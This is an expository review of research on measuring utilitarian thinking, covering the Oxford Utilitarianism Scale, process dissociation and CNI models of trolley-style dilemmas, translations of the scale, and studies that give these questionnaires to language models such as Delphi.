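The figure of .75 is probably too high for moral philosophers in general. The researchers deliberately recruited from both sides of the debate, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, which leans utilitarian, and the conservative Anscombe Bioethics Centre. Recruiting this way widens the range of scores, which raises the correlation between them. But the effect would have to be very large to explain the difference between .75 and .14.

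Nobody knows why the philosophers differ. Studying the arguments may lead people to accept the half of utilitarianism that they first found unattractive. A person moved by the suffering of strangers might come to accept harming a few to help many, while someone with little aversion to causing harm might adopt the impartial aim because it gives them a systematic morality. Alternatively, philosophy may attract people who already accept both halves or neither. The correlation was .74 among the graduate students and .78 among more senior philosophers, so if training is responsible, most of its effect seems to occur early.

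### Who scores high on each subscale

The 282 lay participants also answered questionnaires on their personality and beliefs. A positive number in the table's first row means that people with higher scores found the sacrifice less wrong.

| Measure | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the sacrifice in three dilemmas | .21 | .32 |
| Choosing the "greater good" in three vignettes | .50 | .07 |
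| Agreeing with an explicit statement of utilitarianism | .37 | .16 |
| Amount of an imagined $100 bonus given to charity | .40 | .03 |
| Primary psychopathy | −.09 | .30 |
| Empathic concern | .33 | −.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | .33 | −.19 |
| Religiosity | .15 | close to 0 |

The paper gives the correlation between psychopathy and impartial beneficence as .09 in one place and −.09 in another. The negative value is almost certainly correct, because the subscale figures produce the .11 that the researchers report for the overall score only if the correlation is negative. Either way, the correlation is too small to be significant. Callousness is associated with accepting harm, as in the earlier surveys, but has little to do with whether people think we owe a lot to strangers.

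Empathic concern, or sympathy for people in trouble, correlates positively with the impartial beneficence subscale and negatively with the instrumental harm subscale. This fits Kahane and colleagues' earlier suggestion that the two halves of utilitarianism conflict in ordinary people, and they think it may help explain why so few people become utilitarians. But the researchers measured everything at the same time, so the correlations cannot show that empathy causes either view.

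Earlier studies had generally found religious people to be less utilitarian, but in this study the more religious participants scored slightly higher on impartial beneficence. They were also much less willing to break traditional moral rules. Religiosity correlated at −.48 with this willingness, as measured by statements that the researchers had left out of the scale. These results make sense if religious people dislike utilitarianism's attitude to rules, since giving up one's possessions to help strangers is also a Christian ideal. A single total can hide political differences too. Republicans and Democrats had similar overall scores, but Democrats were higher on beneficence (3.77 against 3.32) and Republicans on harm (3.70 against 3.25).

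### Impartial beneficence and the footbridge

The .21 at the top of the table fits poorly with the group's earlier argument. The group's 2015 studies found no significant link between accepting the sacrifice and answers to the "greater good" vignettes. In the new data, people who scored higher on impartial beneficence rated the sacrifice as less wrong (a correlation of −.21). Instrumental harm is the subscale that should predict answers to these dilemmas, but its correlation with the wrongness ratings, −.32, was not significantly different from that.

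Kahane and colleagues call the result somewhat puzzling. They suggest that the wording may be responsible, since the new dilemmas asked whether a character called Adam should push the man, while the old ones asked whether *you* should. Another possible explanation is that one of the scale's beneficence statements treats failing to help as being as wrong as harming. Anyone who believes this lacks a main reason for refusing to push, because letting five people die is then worse than killing one. They could accept the sacrifice without caring equally about strangers and friends. Correlating responses to the dilemmas with each statement separately would show whether this one accounts for the link.

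The result conflicts with the 2015 findings less than it seems to, because they could both reflect the same small positive correlation, although they used different measures of impartial concern. With 282 people, a correlation of .21 has a margin of error of about .11 either way, and the corresponding 2015 study was compatible with anything up to about .17. It would be wrong to conclude that accepting the sacrifice is unrelated to impartial beneficence, and Kahane and colleagues now allow that some pro-sacrifice answers may reflect a broader impartial outlook. But at a correlation of .21, accepting the sacrifice and impartial beneficence share only about 4% of their variation, so the footbridge dilemma remains a very poor test of that outlook.

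### Prompting people to use intuition or reason

According to Greene's theory, people give utilitarian answers when they deliberate and deontological ones when they follow their feelings. In the 2018 data, people who enjoy effortful thinking scored no higher than others on either subscale. That is weak evidence against the theory, because someone can enjoy thinking and still answer a particular question by instinct. A better test is to change how people think while they fill in the scale. Capraro, Everett and Earp tried this in three experiments with 970 participants, reported in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*.

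Half the participants read that many people believe emotion leads to good decisions, and were told to rely on emotion when answering the nine items. The other half received the same text and instruction with "reason" in place of "emotion". The second experiment used the word "intuition" instead of "emotion" and told participants either to go with their gut feeling or to think each question through.

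| Experiment | Participants | Harm score, emotion or intuition | Harm score, reason | Beneficence score, emotion or intuition | Beneficence score, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 263 | 3.54 | 4.27 | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| 2 | 246 | 4.00 | 4.45 | 4.23 | 4.36 |
| 3 | 461 | 3.82 | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.28 |

People who relied on reason scored about half a point higher on instrumental harm but almost the same on impartial beneficence. Evidence that the prompt affected the two subscales differently, which is the crucial test, was strong in the first and third experiments but fell just short of significance in the second (p = .076). If the results are right, Greene's account applies at most to the part of utilitarianism concerned with instrumental harm, and people do not need to overcome a gut feeling to endorse impartial beneficence.

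The experiments had no group without a prompt, however, so they can't show whether emotion lowered the harm scores or reason raised them. The prompts may also have changed what people thought they were supposed to say. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019), a review of such experiments, warns that participants who see words like "intuition" may give the answer they think an intuitive person would give. This could explain the whole pattern, because people are familiar with the stereotype of a cold reasoner who would sacrifice one person to save many, but have no equally familiar idea of whether a cold reasoner would donate a kidney. Capraro and colleagues reply that time pressure and other less obvious methods have had similar effects on sacrificial dilemmas. This supports the result for instrumental harm, but nobody had run comparable experiments on impartial beneficence.

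Confidence in priming research has also fallen since then. The philosopher Joshua Knobe titled a 2025 blog post *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*. The older research claimed that barely noticeable cues could influence people's judgments. Capraro and colleagues openly told people how to think, so this criticism applies to them less than the worry about stereotypes does.

Every average in the table is higher than the corresponding average from 2018, although the participants came from the same website. The prompts may have raised all the scores, or the samples may have differed. Either way, the 2018 averages are only a loose standard for calling someone's score high or low.

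### Other languages and countries

The French version of the scale behaves much like the English one. Carron, Blanc and colleagues (2023), in *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, gave a translation to 552 people, most of them young women. Two factors fitted the nine items far better than one, scoring .93 against .41 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, though .93 is just below the .95 threshold that Kahane and colleagues had set. The subscales did not correlate significantly with each other (.07). Instrumental harm again correlated with psychopathy (.28), and impartial beneficence with empathic concern (.29). The internal consistency of the beneficence items was .67, a little lower than researchers usually want.

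The French participants averaged 3.19 on instrumental harm and 4.10 on impartial beneficence, almost half a point above the American average of 3.65 for impartial beneficence. This difference may not mean that the French are more impartial, since the average age was 22 in the French sample and 39 in the American one. Translation can also change how easy a statement is to accept. The English scale uses "morally *right*" for harming an innocent person to help several others, while the French version uses "morally *acceptable*". People call many acts acceptable that they would not call right or required, as their answers to the switch case show.

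Carron and colleagues also list studies that did find a positive correlation between the subscales, including a survey of 15,420 people in Latin America by Navajas and colleagues. In a sample that large, even a correlation of .02 is statistically significant, so the subscales could be nearly independent despite a positive result. The size of the correlation therefore matters much more than its significance.

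In a Turkish version of the scale, as Carron and colleagues describe it, the usual correlations with psychopathy and empathic concern were all reversed. Among Turkish students, impartial beneficence was associated with more psychopathy and less empathic concern, while instrumental harm was associated with less psychopathy and more empathic concern. Carron and colleagues think that culture or the use of students may be responsible, but mixing up the two subscales would also reverse all four correlations. It would be sensible to rule out that error before looking for a cultural explanation.

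Comparing average scores between countries requires evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the items relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in each group. Otherwise the same score could reflect different attitudes. *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* (Pascual-Soler, Berrios-Riquelme and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a Spanish version on 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia. The study found the two dimensions in all three countries and confirmed measurement invariance. This supports comparisons among those countries, but not between Spanish and English speakers.

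The Psychological Science Accelerator, an international network of laboratories, ran a large study of moral judgment using translations of the scale without evidence that they were valid. In *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*, Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues returned to those data and reported on each of the 15 versions separately. This is the right approach because a good result for the French version is no evidence that another translation works.

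### Could a Kantian agree?

In *Measuring Impartial Beneficence*, the philosopher Emilian Mihailov (2021) argues that the beneficence half of the scale is mislabelled, because a follower of Kant could endorse its statements as readily as a utilitarian could. Kant, though famous for his strict rules, also held that we have a duty to help people in need simply because they are fellow human beings. He thought that all rational beings belong to a single moral community, in which birth, wealth and nationality do not affect a person's worth. He admired the "friend of humanity", who takes an active interest in everyone's well-being.

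The scale's link to effective altruism, the movement to find and support the most effective ways to help others, does not make its items utilitarian either. The movement draws on Singer's argument about a child drowning in a shallow pond, which rests on the principle that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. This principle applies to a distant famine as much as to a nearby pond. Mihailov points out that someone can accept it without believing that we must always produce the greatest total well-being. None of the five beneficence statements mentions maximizing anything. The statement about equal concern is also limited to human beings, which suits a Kantian better than a utilitarian who wants to include animals.

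Some evidence counts against Mihailov, since the self-described Kantians had the lowest scores of all in the sample of philosophers. He replies that respondents may have had a crude version of Kant in mind, and that answering the questions about torture and oppression in the same sitting may have turned critics of utilitarianism against the whole scale. He could have added that there seem to have been only four Kantians, because 18 of the 22 deontologists in the sample chose "other forms of deontology". He proposes a much better test, which is to ask experts on Kant how easily each beneficence statement can be justified in Kantian terms, without showing them the harm items.

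The best reply is that the scale has two halves for this reason. A Kantian who agrees with the beneficence statements will reject the ones about torturing and killing innocent people, and so will be classed as an "impartial" rather than a utilitarian. Kahane and colleagues say they want to measure how close people come to utilitarianism, not to distinguish between the many ways of rejecting it. On this view, a Kantian is closer to utilitarianism than someone who cares only about their own family.

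This reply works as a defence of the scale as a whole, but anyone who gives it has to accept Mihailov's main point about the subscale. Kahane objected to the footbridge dilemma because people with many different outlooks can accept the sacrifice. The same is true of impartial beneficence, so a high score on that subscale alone does not identify a utilitarian either. Everett and Kahane (2020) similarly suggest in *Switching Tracks?* that some people may make impartial choices because they care less about themselves or have weak attachments to family and country.

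A high score on both halves of the scale does not prove that someone is a utilitarian. Someone might believe in demanding duties to strangers and also think that the rule against harming can be broken when hundreds of lives are at stake. They could agree with most of the nine statements and still refuse to kill one person to save two. Kahane and colleagues acknowledge that the scale does not directly measure the commitment to maximizing the good.

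### Impartiality or strict duty?

Mihailov also observes that only one of the five beneficence statements, the one about caring equally for everyone, is directly about impartiality. The statements about the kidney, the leg and the spare money concern how much morality can demand of us, and the remaining one concerns the difference between harming and failing to help. The emphasis on self-sacrifice, which Kahane and colleagues list among the scale's limitations, considerably affects how we should read a score.

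Suppose Ben strongly agrees that everyone's well-being matters equally (7), but thinks that large sacrifices are admirable but not compulsory. He gives 2 to the kidney, leg and money items, and 3 to the claim that failing to help is as bad as harming. His score is 16/5 = 3.2, which is below average. Clara puts her own family first and completely rejects equal concern (1), but she has a strict view of duty in general. She gives 6 to the kidney and leg items and 5 to the other two, for a score of 23/5 = 4.6. Clara therefore scores well above Ben on impartial beneficence, although only Ben believes that everyone's well-being matters equally.

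The factor loadings suggest that this possibility is real. In both of the original samples, the kidney and leg statements had the highest loadings on the beneficence factor, and the equal-concern statement had the lowest (.44 in the first sample and .38 in the second). The factor shared by the five statements therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in answers to the equal-concern statement, which is the only one directly about impartiality. In the French sample, the equal-concern statement loaded about as highly as the leg statement.

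The early list contained more statements about impartiality. One said it would be better to save three strangers' children than one's own child, and another that helping people in a faraway country is as important as helping one's neighbours. Both fell into the beneficence group at first, but the researchers later dropped them, largely because their loadings were weak. Dropping them improved the statistical fit but moved the subscale further from the impartiality it is named for.

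Everett and Kahane would say that demandingness is part of what the subscale should measure. In common-sense morality, great sacrifices for strangers are praiseworthy but not required, whereas utilitarianism requires them. If my interests count for no more than yours, and my spare kidney would save your life, impartiality seems to lead directly to a duty to give it up. This explains well why a utilitarian would agree with the statements, but it doesn't show that everyone who disagrees is partial. Many people think that nobody owes anyone a kidney, and would be just as reluctant to demand one from a stranger as to give up their own.

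The subscale does measure some impartiality towards other people. It correlated at more than .31 with each of the three "greater good" vignettes, one of which was about favouring one's own country when giving to charity, and people with high scores identified more with humanity as a whole. A high score is reasonable evidence that someone believes in demanding duties to strangers, but a low score is harder to interpret because it can reflect either favouritism towards oneself and one's family or just a reluctance to call any great sacrifice a duty. The same difficulty applies to low scores from the language models that researchers have since tested. New items could separate the two explanations by asking whom we should help first when helping either person would require the same sacrifice.

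## Statistical methods that separate concern for outcomes from rejection of harm

Kahane's group responded to the problems with sacrificial dilemmas by writing a questionnaire. Other psychologists kept the dilemmas but changed the scoring, because a yes-or-no answer mixes concern for the outcome with objection to causing harm. Someone may push the man off the footbridge because they care a great deal about the five people on the track, or because they have little objection to killing him. A refusal may likewise reflect a strong feeling that killing is wrong, or little concern for the five. The answer shows which consideration was stronger, but not how strong either one was.

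In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) estimated concern for outcomes and rejection of harm separately using process dissociation, a method Larry Jacoby developed for memory research. They presented each dilemma in two versions, with the same harm but different benefits, and measured how much people's answers changed.

### How process dissociation works

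Conway, Dawtry and colleagues (2024) used ten dilemmas in *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, each with a high-benefit and a low-benefit version. In one, a firefighter can free five people on the third floor of a burning building by smashing in a wall, but this will trap someone on the second floor, who will die from the smoke. Unless the firefighter acts, the five will die in the high-benefit version but only be injured in the low-benefit version. Concern for outcomes and rejection of harm both count against killing someone to prevent injuries, but they conflict when killing someone would save five lives.

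The method assumes that the outcome settles a person's answer with probability U. When it does, the person rejects the harm in the low-benefit version and accepts it in the high-benefit version. When it does not, the person rejects the harm in either version with probability D. If neither consideration settles the answer, the person accepts the harm. These assumptions give two equations:

rejection when the harm does not produce the better outcome = U + (1 − U)D

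rejection when the harm does produce the better outcome = (1 − U)D

U is the rejection rate for low-benefit harms minus the rejection rate for high-benefit harms, and D is the rejection rate for high-benefit harms divided by (1 − U). If someone rejects 90% of the low-benefit harms and 60% of the high-benefit ones, U is .90 − .60 = .30 and D is .60/.70 = .86. The table compares this person with other imaginary respondents.

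| Respondent | Rejects low-benefit harm | Rejects high-benefit harm | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the example | 90% | 60% | .30 | .86 |
| Someone who never accepts a low-benefit harm | 100% | 60% | .40 | 1.00 |
| Someone who often accepts low-benefit harms | 70% | 60% | .10 | .67 |
| Someone who rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Someone who answers by tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | .50 |
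| A consistent utilitarian | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | undefined |

The first three respondents would look identical in an ordinary trolley study, which includes only high-benefit dilemmas. Process dissociation adds dilemmas in which the killing achieves little, and their answers to these differ greatly from one another. The utilitarian has no D score because the outcome determines every answer, leaving no cases from which to estimate D.

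A person who rejects the harmful action in every dilemma gets the highest possible D score, whether they believe in an absolute rule against killing or say no to every question without reading it. If researchers coded refusals as rejections, a language model that refused every question would also score U = 0 and D = 1, and would look like a pure deontologist even though it had made no moral judgments.

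Individual scores are also imprecise. With ten pairs, the standard error of U for the person in the example is about .18, so an estimate of .30 is compatible with values from zero to about .65. Averages over hundreds of people are much more reliable. Researchers cannot use the answers to test the method's assumptions, because two equations with two unknowns fit almost any pair of rejection rates perfectly.

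### What changes the two scores

Conway and Gawronski tried to change each score separately. Giving people an extra mental task while they answered lowered U but didn't change D. Making the harm more vivid to encourage empathy raised D but had no effect on U. Both results fit Greene's theory that deliberation supports pro-sacrifice answers and emotion supports rejection.

The results are weaker evidence about what the deliberation consists of. Everett and Kahane point out that time pressure made no difference in dilemmas where killing one person would save 500. People may need to think only when the benefit is close to the point where they would give up the rule against killing. That would fit Kahane's idea that people are weighing two duties.

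D, too, measures more than commitment to a rule. In the first of the 2024 studies, half of the 192 participants read that the potential victim had knowingly put the others in danger, in the firefighter case by starting the fire for fun. Their D scores were about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower than those of participants who read about an innocent victim, while U did not differ significantly. An absolute rule against killing would protect the arsonist too, though some deontologists think that people who create a threat lose part of their protection. The researchers warn that U and D describe patterns of answers, which may resemble a philosophical position without coming from a commitment to it.

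### The reply to the 2015 surveys

In *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), including Greene, used process dissociation to respond to the surveys in which Kahane's group had found no link between accepting the sacrifice and impartial concern. They distinguished five levels at which a judgment might count as utilitarian, and explained that they had long used the word for any judgment that favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophical commitments. The paper reports seven studies, two of philosophers and five of lay people.

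Conway and Kahane, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discuss data from 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. Those who identified as consequentialists accepted sacrificial harm more often than those who identified as deontologists or virtue ethicists. This shows that the dilemmas bear on a real philosophical disagreement, but not that other people who accept the sacrifice are utilitarians. Conway calls that inference a non sequitur. He compares accepting the sacrifice to choosing a house, since people can choose the same house for different reasons without changing what it is.

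The five lay studies are more relevant to the dispute. When Conway and colleagues scored the dilemmas in the usual way, they reproduced many of the 2015 results, including the link between antisocial traits and accepting the sacrifice. When they scored U and D separately, antisocial traits predicted lower D but not higher U. Conway had already reported this pattern in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* for the three traits that Bartels and Pizarro studied: psychopathy, Machiavellianism and a sense that life is meaningless.

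Antisocial traits also predict somewhat lower U. Suppose that callousness reduces U from .30 to .20 and D from .86 to .60. Rejection of high-benefit harm then falls from 60% to 48%, so the callous person gives more pro-sacrifice answers despite being less responsive to outcomes. People who care a lot about being moral, are deeply convinced that harm is wrong, or hate to see others suffer tend to score higher on both U and D. Conway argues that such people experience a genuine dilemma, because they care about both the victim and the five.

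This is a good answer to the suggestion that pro-sacrifice judgments mainly reflect egoism or callousness. If responsiveness to outcomes came from antisocial attitudes, callous people should have more of it. But the evidence for a positive moral concern depends heavily on the low-benefit dilemmas. Conway says most links with moral traits disappear in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. U is the rate of rejecting low-benefit harm minus the rate of rejecting high-benefit harm, so if people with and without a moral trait reject high-benefit harm equally often, any difference in U must come from low-benefit harm. People with the trait then score higher because they are more likely to reject killing someone to prevent an injury. Utilitarians, Kantians and nearly everyone else would also reject that, so the higher score is little evidence about why anyone accepts killing one person to save five.

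Careless answers could produce part of the same pattern. Someone who answers at random will have a U near zero, a middling D, and a psychopathy score near the middle of the scale, which is higher than most people's. Excluding participants who fail attention checks reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Why saving more lives is not yet impartiality

Kahane accepts that process dissociation can separate concern for saving lives from indifference to killing. But he denies that concern for saving lives is distinctively utilitarian, as he did for ordinary pro-sacrifice answers, because a utilitarian would also have to kill one person to save two. Everett and Kahane found no evidence that lay people with high U scores would agree to that.

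As the table of imaginary respondents shows, U cannot reliably distinguish a consistent utilitarian from someone who thinks the rule against killing can be broken to save five lives but not two. If every high-benefit dilemma involved at least five lives, this second person would reject every low-benefit harm and accept every high-benefit one, and both would have a U of 1. The standard set includes an exception, a car accident in which the driver will hit either an old woman or a young woman and her child, but this is only one of ten pairs, so a different answer there would lower U only to .90.

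Kahane also objects that a choice among unnamed strangers on a railway track does not test whether someone would put themselves, their family or their compatriots first. Kahane and colleagues observe that someone might risk their life for a drowning child without seeing any reason to give up an affluent lifestyle for children abroad. Ordinary morality admires heroism in emergencies. A person might also die for their family or country, which is an extreme sacrifice but not an impartial one.

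The 2018 studies support Kahane here. U was uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the views that affluent people should do more for the poor in developing countries and that we must tackle climate change to protect future generations. Conway and colleagues concluded that U measures a wish to keep harm as low as possible in the situation at hand, which need not extend to doing the most good for the world as a whole. Both sides therefore agree on the most important finding, that people can respond to the number of lives at stake in a dilemma without being impartial in the rest of their moral views.

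Conway and Kahane still disagree, partly about how to use the word "utilitarian" but more substantially about whether studying these dilemmas can explain how people reach other utilitarian conclusions. Conway thinks the dilemmas are worth studying anyway, since doctors, judges and police officers face real choices between harming one person and protecting others. Kahane replies that the processes behind judgments about harm seem to differ from those behind judgments about self-sacrifice and distant strangers.

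### Dilemmas about sacrificing oneself

If concern for outcomes is general, people who respond to outcomes when someone else would be sacrificed should also do so when they would be sacrificed themselves. Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, tested this by extending process dissociation to self-sacrifice. Two of his four scores came from the usual dilemmas and correspond to U and D. The other two came from dilemmas in which respondents could sacrifice themselves, and separated responsiveness to outcomes from general altruism.

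The four main studies had 1,418 participants in total. Those who did better on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more responsive to outcomes in both kinds of dilemma. Telling people to rely on reason also raised both outcome scores, and a preregistered study reproduced the effect. Simpson identified three groups from the answers, and one of them scored highest on both outcome measures and on the reflection test. This suggests that responsiveness to outcomes extends beyond sacrificing other people.

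Capraro and colleagues had found that telling people to rely on reason raised instrumental harm scores but not impartial beneficence scores. This is compatible with the link between Simpson's outcome score and the reflection test, because impartial beneficence and the outcome score measure different things. Impartial beneficence scores rise when someone accepts more demanding duties, whereas the outcome score rises when someone distinguishes more sharply between worthwhile and pointless sacrifices. Refusing to die for a trivial benefit contributes to the outcome score as much as agreeing to die for a large one. Careful readers will notice the difference between the paired versions more often, so attention might explain some of the link with the reflection test.

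Attention less readily explains Simpson's results with real choices. People with higher outcome scores, in either kind of dilemma, gave more in a public goods game, where players can contribute to a common fund that benefits the group or keep their money and still benefit from others' contributions. A preregistered study replicated this result. Giving in the game is better evidence of moral concern than agreeing with a statement about generosity, though helping one's own group in a game is very different from helping strangers abroad.

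Simpson's fifth study came closer to testing impartiality by varying the relationship between the people involved. The relationship affected responsiveness to outcomes less than it affected general altruism, so people who weigh the results of a self-sacrifice may be somewhat less partial than people who are only ready to make one. This is the best evidence in these studies against Kahane's view that concern for outcomes stays local. But being less affected by relationships falls well short of counting everyone equally.

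### The CNI model

A high D score in process dissociation could also come from a general reluctance to act rather than a moral norm against killing, because rejecting the harm means doing nothing in every dilemma the method uses. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model to separate the two. The model estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

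The model needs dilemmas in which the norm requires someone to *act*. In a modified version of the firefighter case, a colleague is about to smash the wall and kill the person on the second floor, and following the norm against killing means stopping him. Stopping him leads to the worse outcome if the five would then die, but to the better one if they would only be injured. Combining the two kinds of norm with the two kinds of outcome gives four types of dilemma.

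| What the norm says | Which choice has the better outcome | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Do not act | Acting | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Do not act | Not acting | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Act | Acting | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Act | Not acting | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

In the formulas, a person answers according to the consequences with probability C. If not, the person follows the norm with probability N. If the person does neither, they choose inaction with probability I and action otherwise.

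The first two rows describe the same situations as process dissociation, and comparing the formulas shows that D = N + (1 − N)I. The D of .86 in the earlier example could therefore come entirely from sensitivity to the norm (N = .86, I = 0), from both parameters (N = .60, I = .65), or entirely from I (N = 0, I = .86).

The CNI model is much better than process dissociation at distinguishing a moral objection from a habit of saying no. Someone who answers no to every proposed action scores D = 1 under process dissociation. Under the CNI model, the same person scores C = 0, N = 0 and I = 1, because they also decline to stop other people from killing. A person who always follows the norm against killing would refuse to kill but would step in to prevent a killing, and would score N = 1.

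The CNI model's main weakness is its assumption that sensitivity to consequences (C) and sensitivity to norms (N) stay the same across all types of dilemma. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, object that the benefits are very unequal. A high-benefit dilemma may involve saving five lives and a low-benefit one sparing people mild discomfort, so there is no reason to expect consequences to settle the answer equally often in both. People may also respond more strongly to the norm when they would do the killing themselves than when they would have to stop someone else from killing. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that statistical models predicted people's answers better when C and N could vary.

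Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also let participants skip a dilemma when they were undecided. Participants skipped more often when the norm and the outcome conflicted, which the original model cannot explain. In that model, people are undecided with probability (1 − C)(1 − N) in every type of dilemma, and consequences always override the norm when both might apply. They added a step at which people can notice the conflict and either resolve it or skip, and the resulting model fitted the data better. Process dissociation also assumes that sensitivity to outcomes is the same at different levels of benefit, so the criticism of that assumption applies to U as well.

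The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin objected that in some of the original CNI dilemmas, following the norm meant overruling a colleague or superior. People might hold back from fear of retaliation or respect for authority, and the model would wrongly score their reluctance as weak concern about killing or a general preference for inaction. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer avoided the problem by having an assistant set up the harmful action, so that participants could reverse it without defying anyone.

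### A new test of the dispute

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer used their improved model to compare three explanations of why people accept sacrificial harm: a general concern for the greater good, a moral concern that does not extend far beyond the dilemmas, and antisocial motives. In two sessions a week apart, 787 people judged 24 dilemmas. They also read arguments between imaginary participants who had answered differently, and chose whose work should be approved for payment.

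These choices divided people into four groups. About 54% consistently sided with the participant who rejected sacrifice and 22% with the one who accepted it. Another 10% accepted harm as a side effect but not as a means, in line with the doctrine of double effect. The remaining 14% had no strong view about sacrificing others but thought people were obliged to make altruistic sacrifices themselves.

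The results best supported restricted moral concern. Among people who accepted sacrifice, those with higher psychopathy scores were less sensitive to consequences, which counts against antisocial motives. A general concern was also less well supported, because sensitivity to consequences was not reliably linked to identifying with all of humanity.

In a further test, participants could let a trolley kill five people, divert it to kill a stranger, or sacrifice themselves. The group that accepted sacrificing others and the double-effect group had the strongest preferences for killing the stranger. Only the altruistic group preferred to sacrifice themselves. One person dies whether participants choose the stranger or themselves, so an impartial utilitarian has no reason to favour their own life. A strong preference for killing the stranger suggests that people who attend closely to the number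 of lives saved may still give their own life extra weight.

However, the group that accepted sacrifice condemned selfish choices in Kahane's "greater good" vignettes more strongly than the group that rejected sacrifice. Their moral concern may therefore extend a little beyond trolley cases, although the altruistic group condemned selfish choices most strongly.

### Applying the methods to a language model

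Researchers could calculate U and D for a single language model by presenting both versions of each dilemma many times. Repetition would make the rejection rates for those dilemmas more precise, but ten pairs would still be a small sample of the situations in which harming one person might help others. Researchers would also need to treat refusals separately from rejections. If a model rejects 90% of low-benefit harms and 60% of high-benefit ones when it answers, but refuses half of all the questions, counting refusals as rejections raises the rates to 95% and 80%. This lowers U from .30 to .15 and raises D from .86 to .94, although the model's judgments have not changed. Leaving the refusals out restores the original scores, provided that the model does not refuse selectively.

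If the same refusals were coded as "no", the CNI model, which researchers have also applied to groups of language models, would count them as a preference for inaction. This is more accurate but still treats a failure to answer as a choice within the dilemma. The skip option in Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's version suits refusals better, though a model may decline because of its safety training rather than because it is undecided.

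Some research on language models measures U and D in the people using them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o to argue from either deontological or utilitarian principles. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two versions. The deontological version raised only people's D, and the utilitarian version raised only their U. Both effects were still present two weeks later. This supports the idea that the two scores can change independently. However, participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the arguments about those cases without changing their wider moral outlook.

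## Questionnaire studies: language models' scores on the scale

Researchers have been giving language models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale since at least 2022. There is much better evidence that models strongly reject instrumental harm than that they strongly endorse impartial beneficence, though the results are usually summarized as showing both. In the largest study, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored no higher than ordinary people on impartial beneficence. That study tested models from 2023 and 2024, all long since superseded, and very few researchers have published scores for newer ones.

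### Delphi, a system trained to give moral verdicts

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021. Its developers trained a general language model on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, taken from datasets that crowd workers had labelled. A user describes an action, and Delphi returns a label (good, bad or discretionary) and a short comment such as "It's ok."

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, wanted to know what general principles Delphi had learned from many individual cases. Delphi could not answer on a scale from 1 to 7, so the researchers rewrote each of the nine statements as two scenarios. The agreement scenario describes doing what a utilitarian would recommend, and the disagreement scenario describes not doing it. A label that matches the utilitarian verdict earns 1 point, and "discretionary" earns half a point.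 The table gives their example, the statement about losing a leg.

| Scenario | Utilitarian verdict | Delphi's label | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificing your leg when nothing else will save someone's life | Good | Good | 1 |
| Not sacrificing your leg in that situation | Bad | Discretionary | 0.5 |

Delphi got a perfect score on the agreement scenarios for impartial beneficence and approved of none of the agreement scenarios for instrumental harm. It labelled most of the disagreement scenarios discretionary. For instance, it labelled torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb as wrong, but it didn't label *not* torturing the person as right.

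The perfect score is weaker evidence of impartial beneficence than it looks. The scale's statement is that we are morally *required* to give up the leg, but the agreement scenario only tests whether Delphi considers giving it up good, as most people would. Only the disagreement scenario tests for a duty, and there Delphi's label implied that keeping the leg is optional, which is the common-sense view rather than the utilitarian one. The rewriting preserves the meaning of the harm statements much better, because anyone who calls the torture wrong must also deny that it is permissible.

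Fraser and colleagues think Delphi's answers reflect the views of the people who labelled its training data, who were mostly young, white and educated and probably leaned liberal. They note that Democrats score higher than Republicans on impartial beneficence. But Kahane and colleagues' respondents averaged only 3.65, a slight disagreement, and they were recruited from Mechanical Turk, where some of Delphi's annotators also worked. If the annotators were similar to these respondents, Delphi's perfect score can't simply reflect how they would have answered the scale. The change from "required" to "good" explains the score better.

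Fraser and colleagues also tested Delphi on dilemmas. Because it had rejected instrumental harm on the questionnaire, they predicted that it would reject throwing the switch, the most famous case, but Delphi approved. It rejected pushing the man off the footbridge and making the sacrifice in eight other cases, as its questionnaire answers suggested it would. Delphi's negative labels did not always indicate a moral objection, since it also labelled 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad.

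### How the Greatest Good Benchmark works

Fraser and colleagues adapted a validated utilitarianism scale for language models about two years before *The Greatest Good Benchmark* first appeared at a 2024 conference, although Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) describe their benchmark as the first work to do so. The benchmark tests 15 general-purpose chat models, whereas Fraser and colleagues tested one specialised system. It also keeps the original statements and seven-point answers, so its scores can be compared with human ones.

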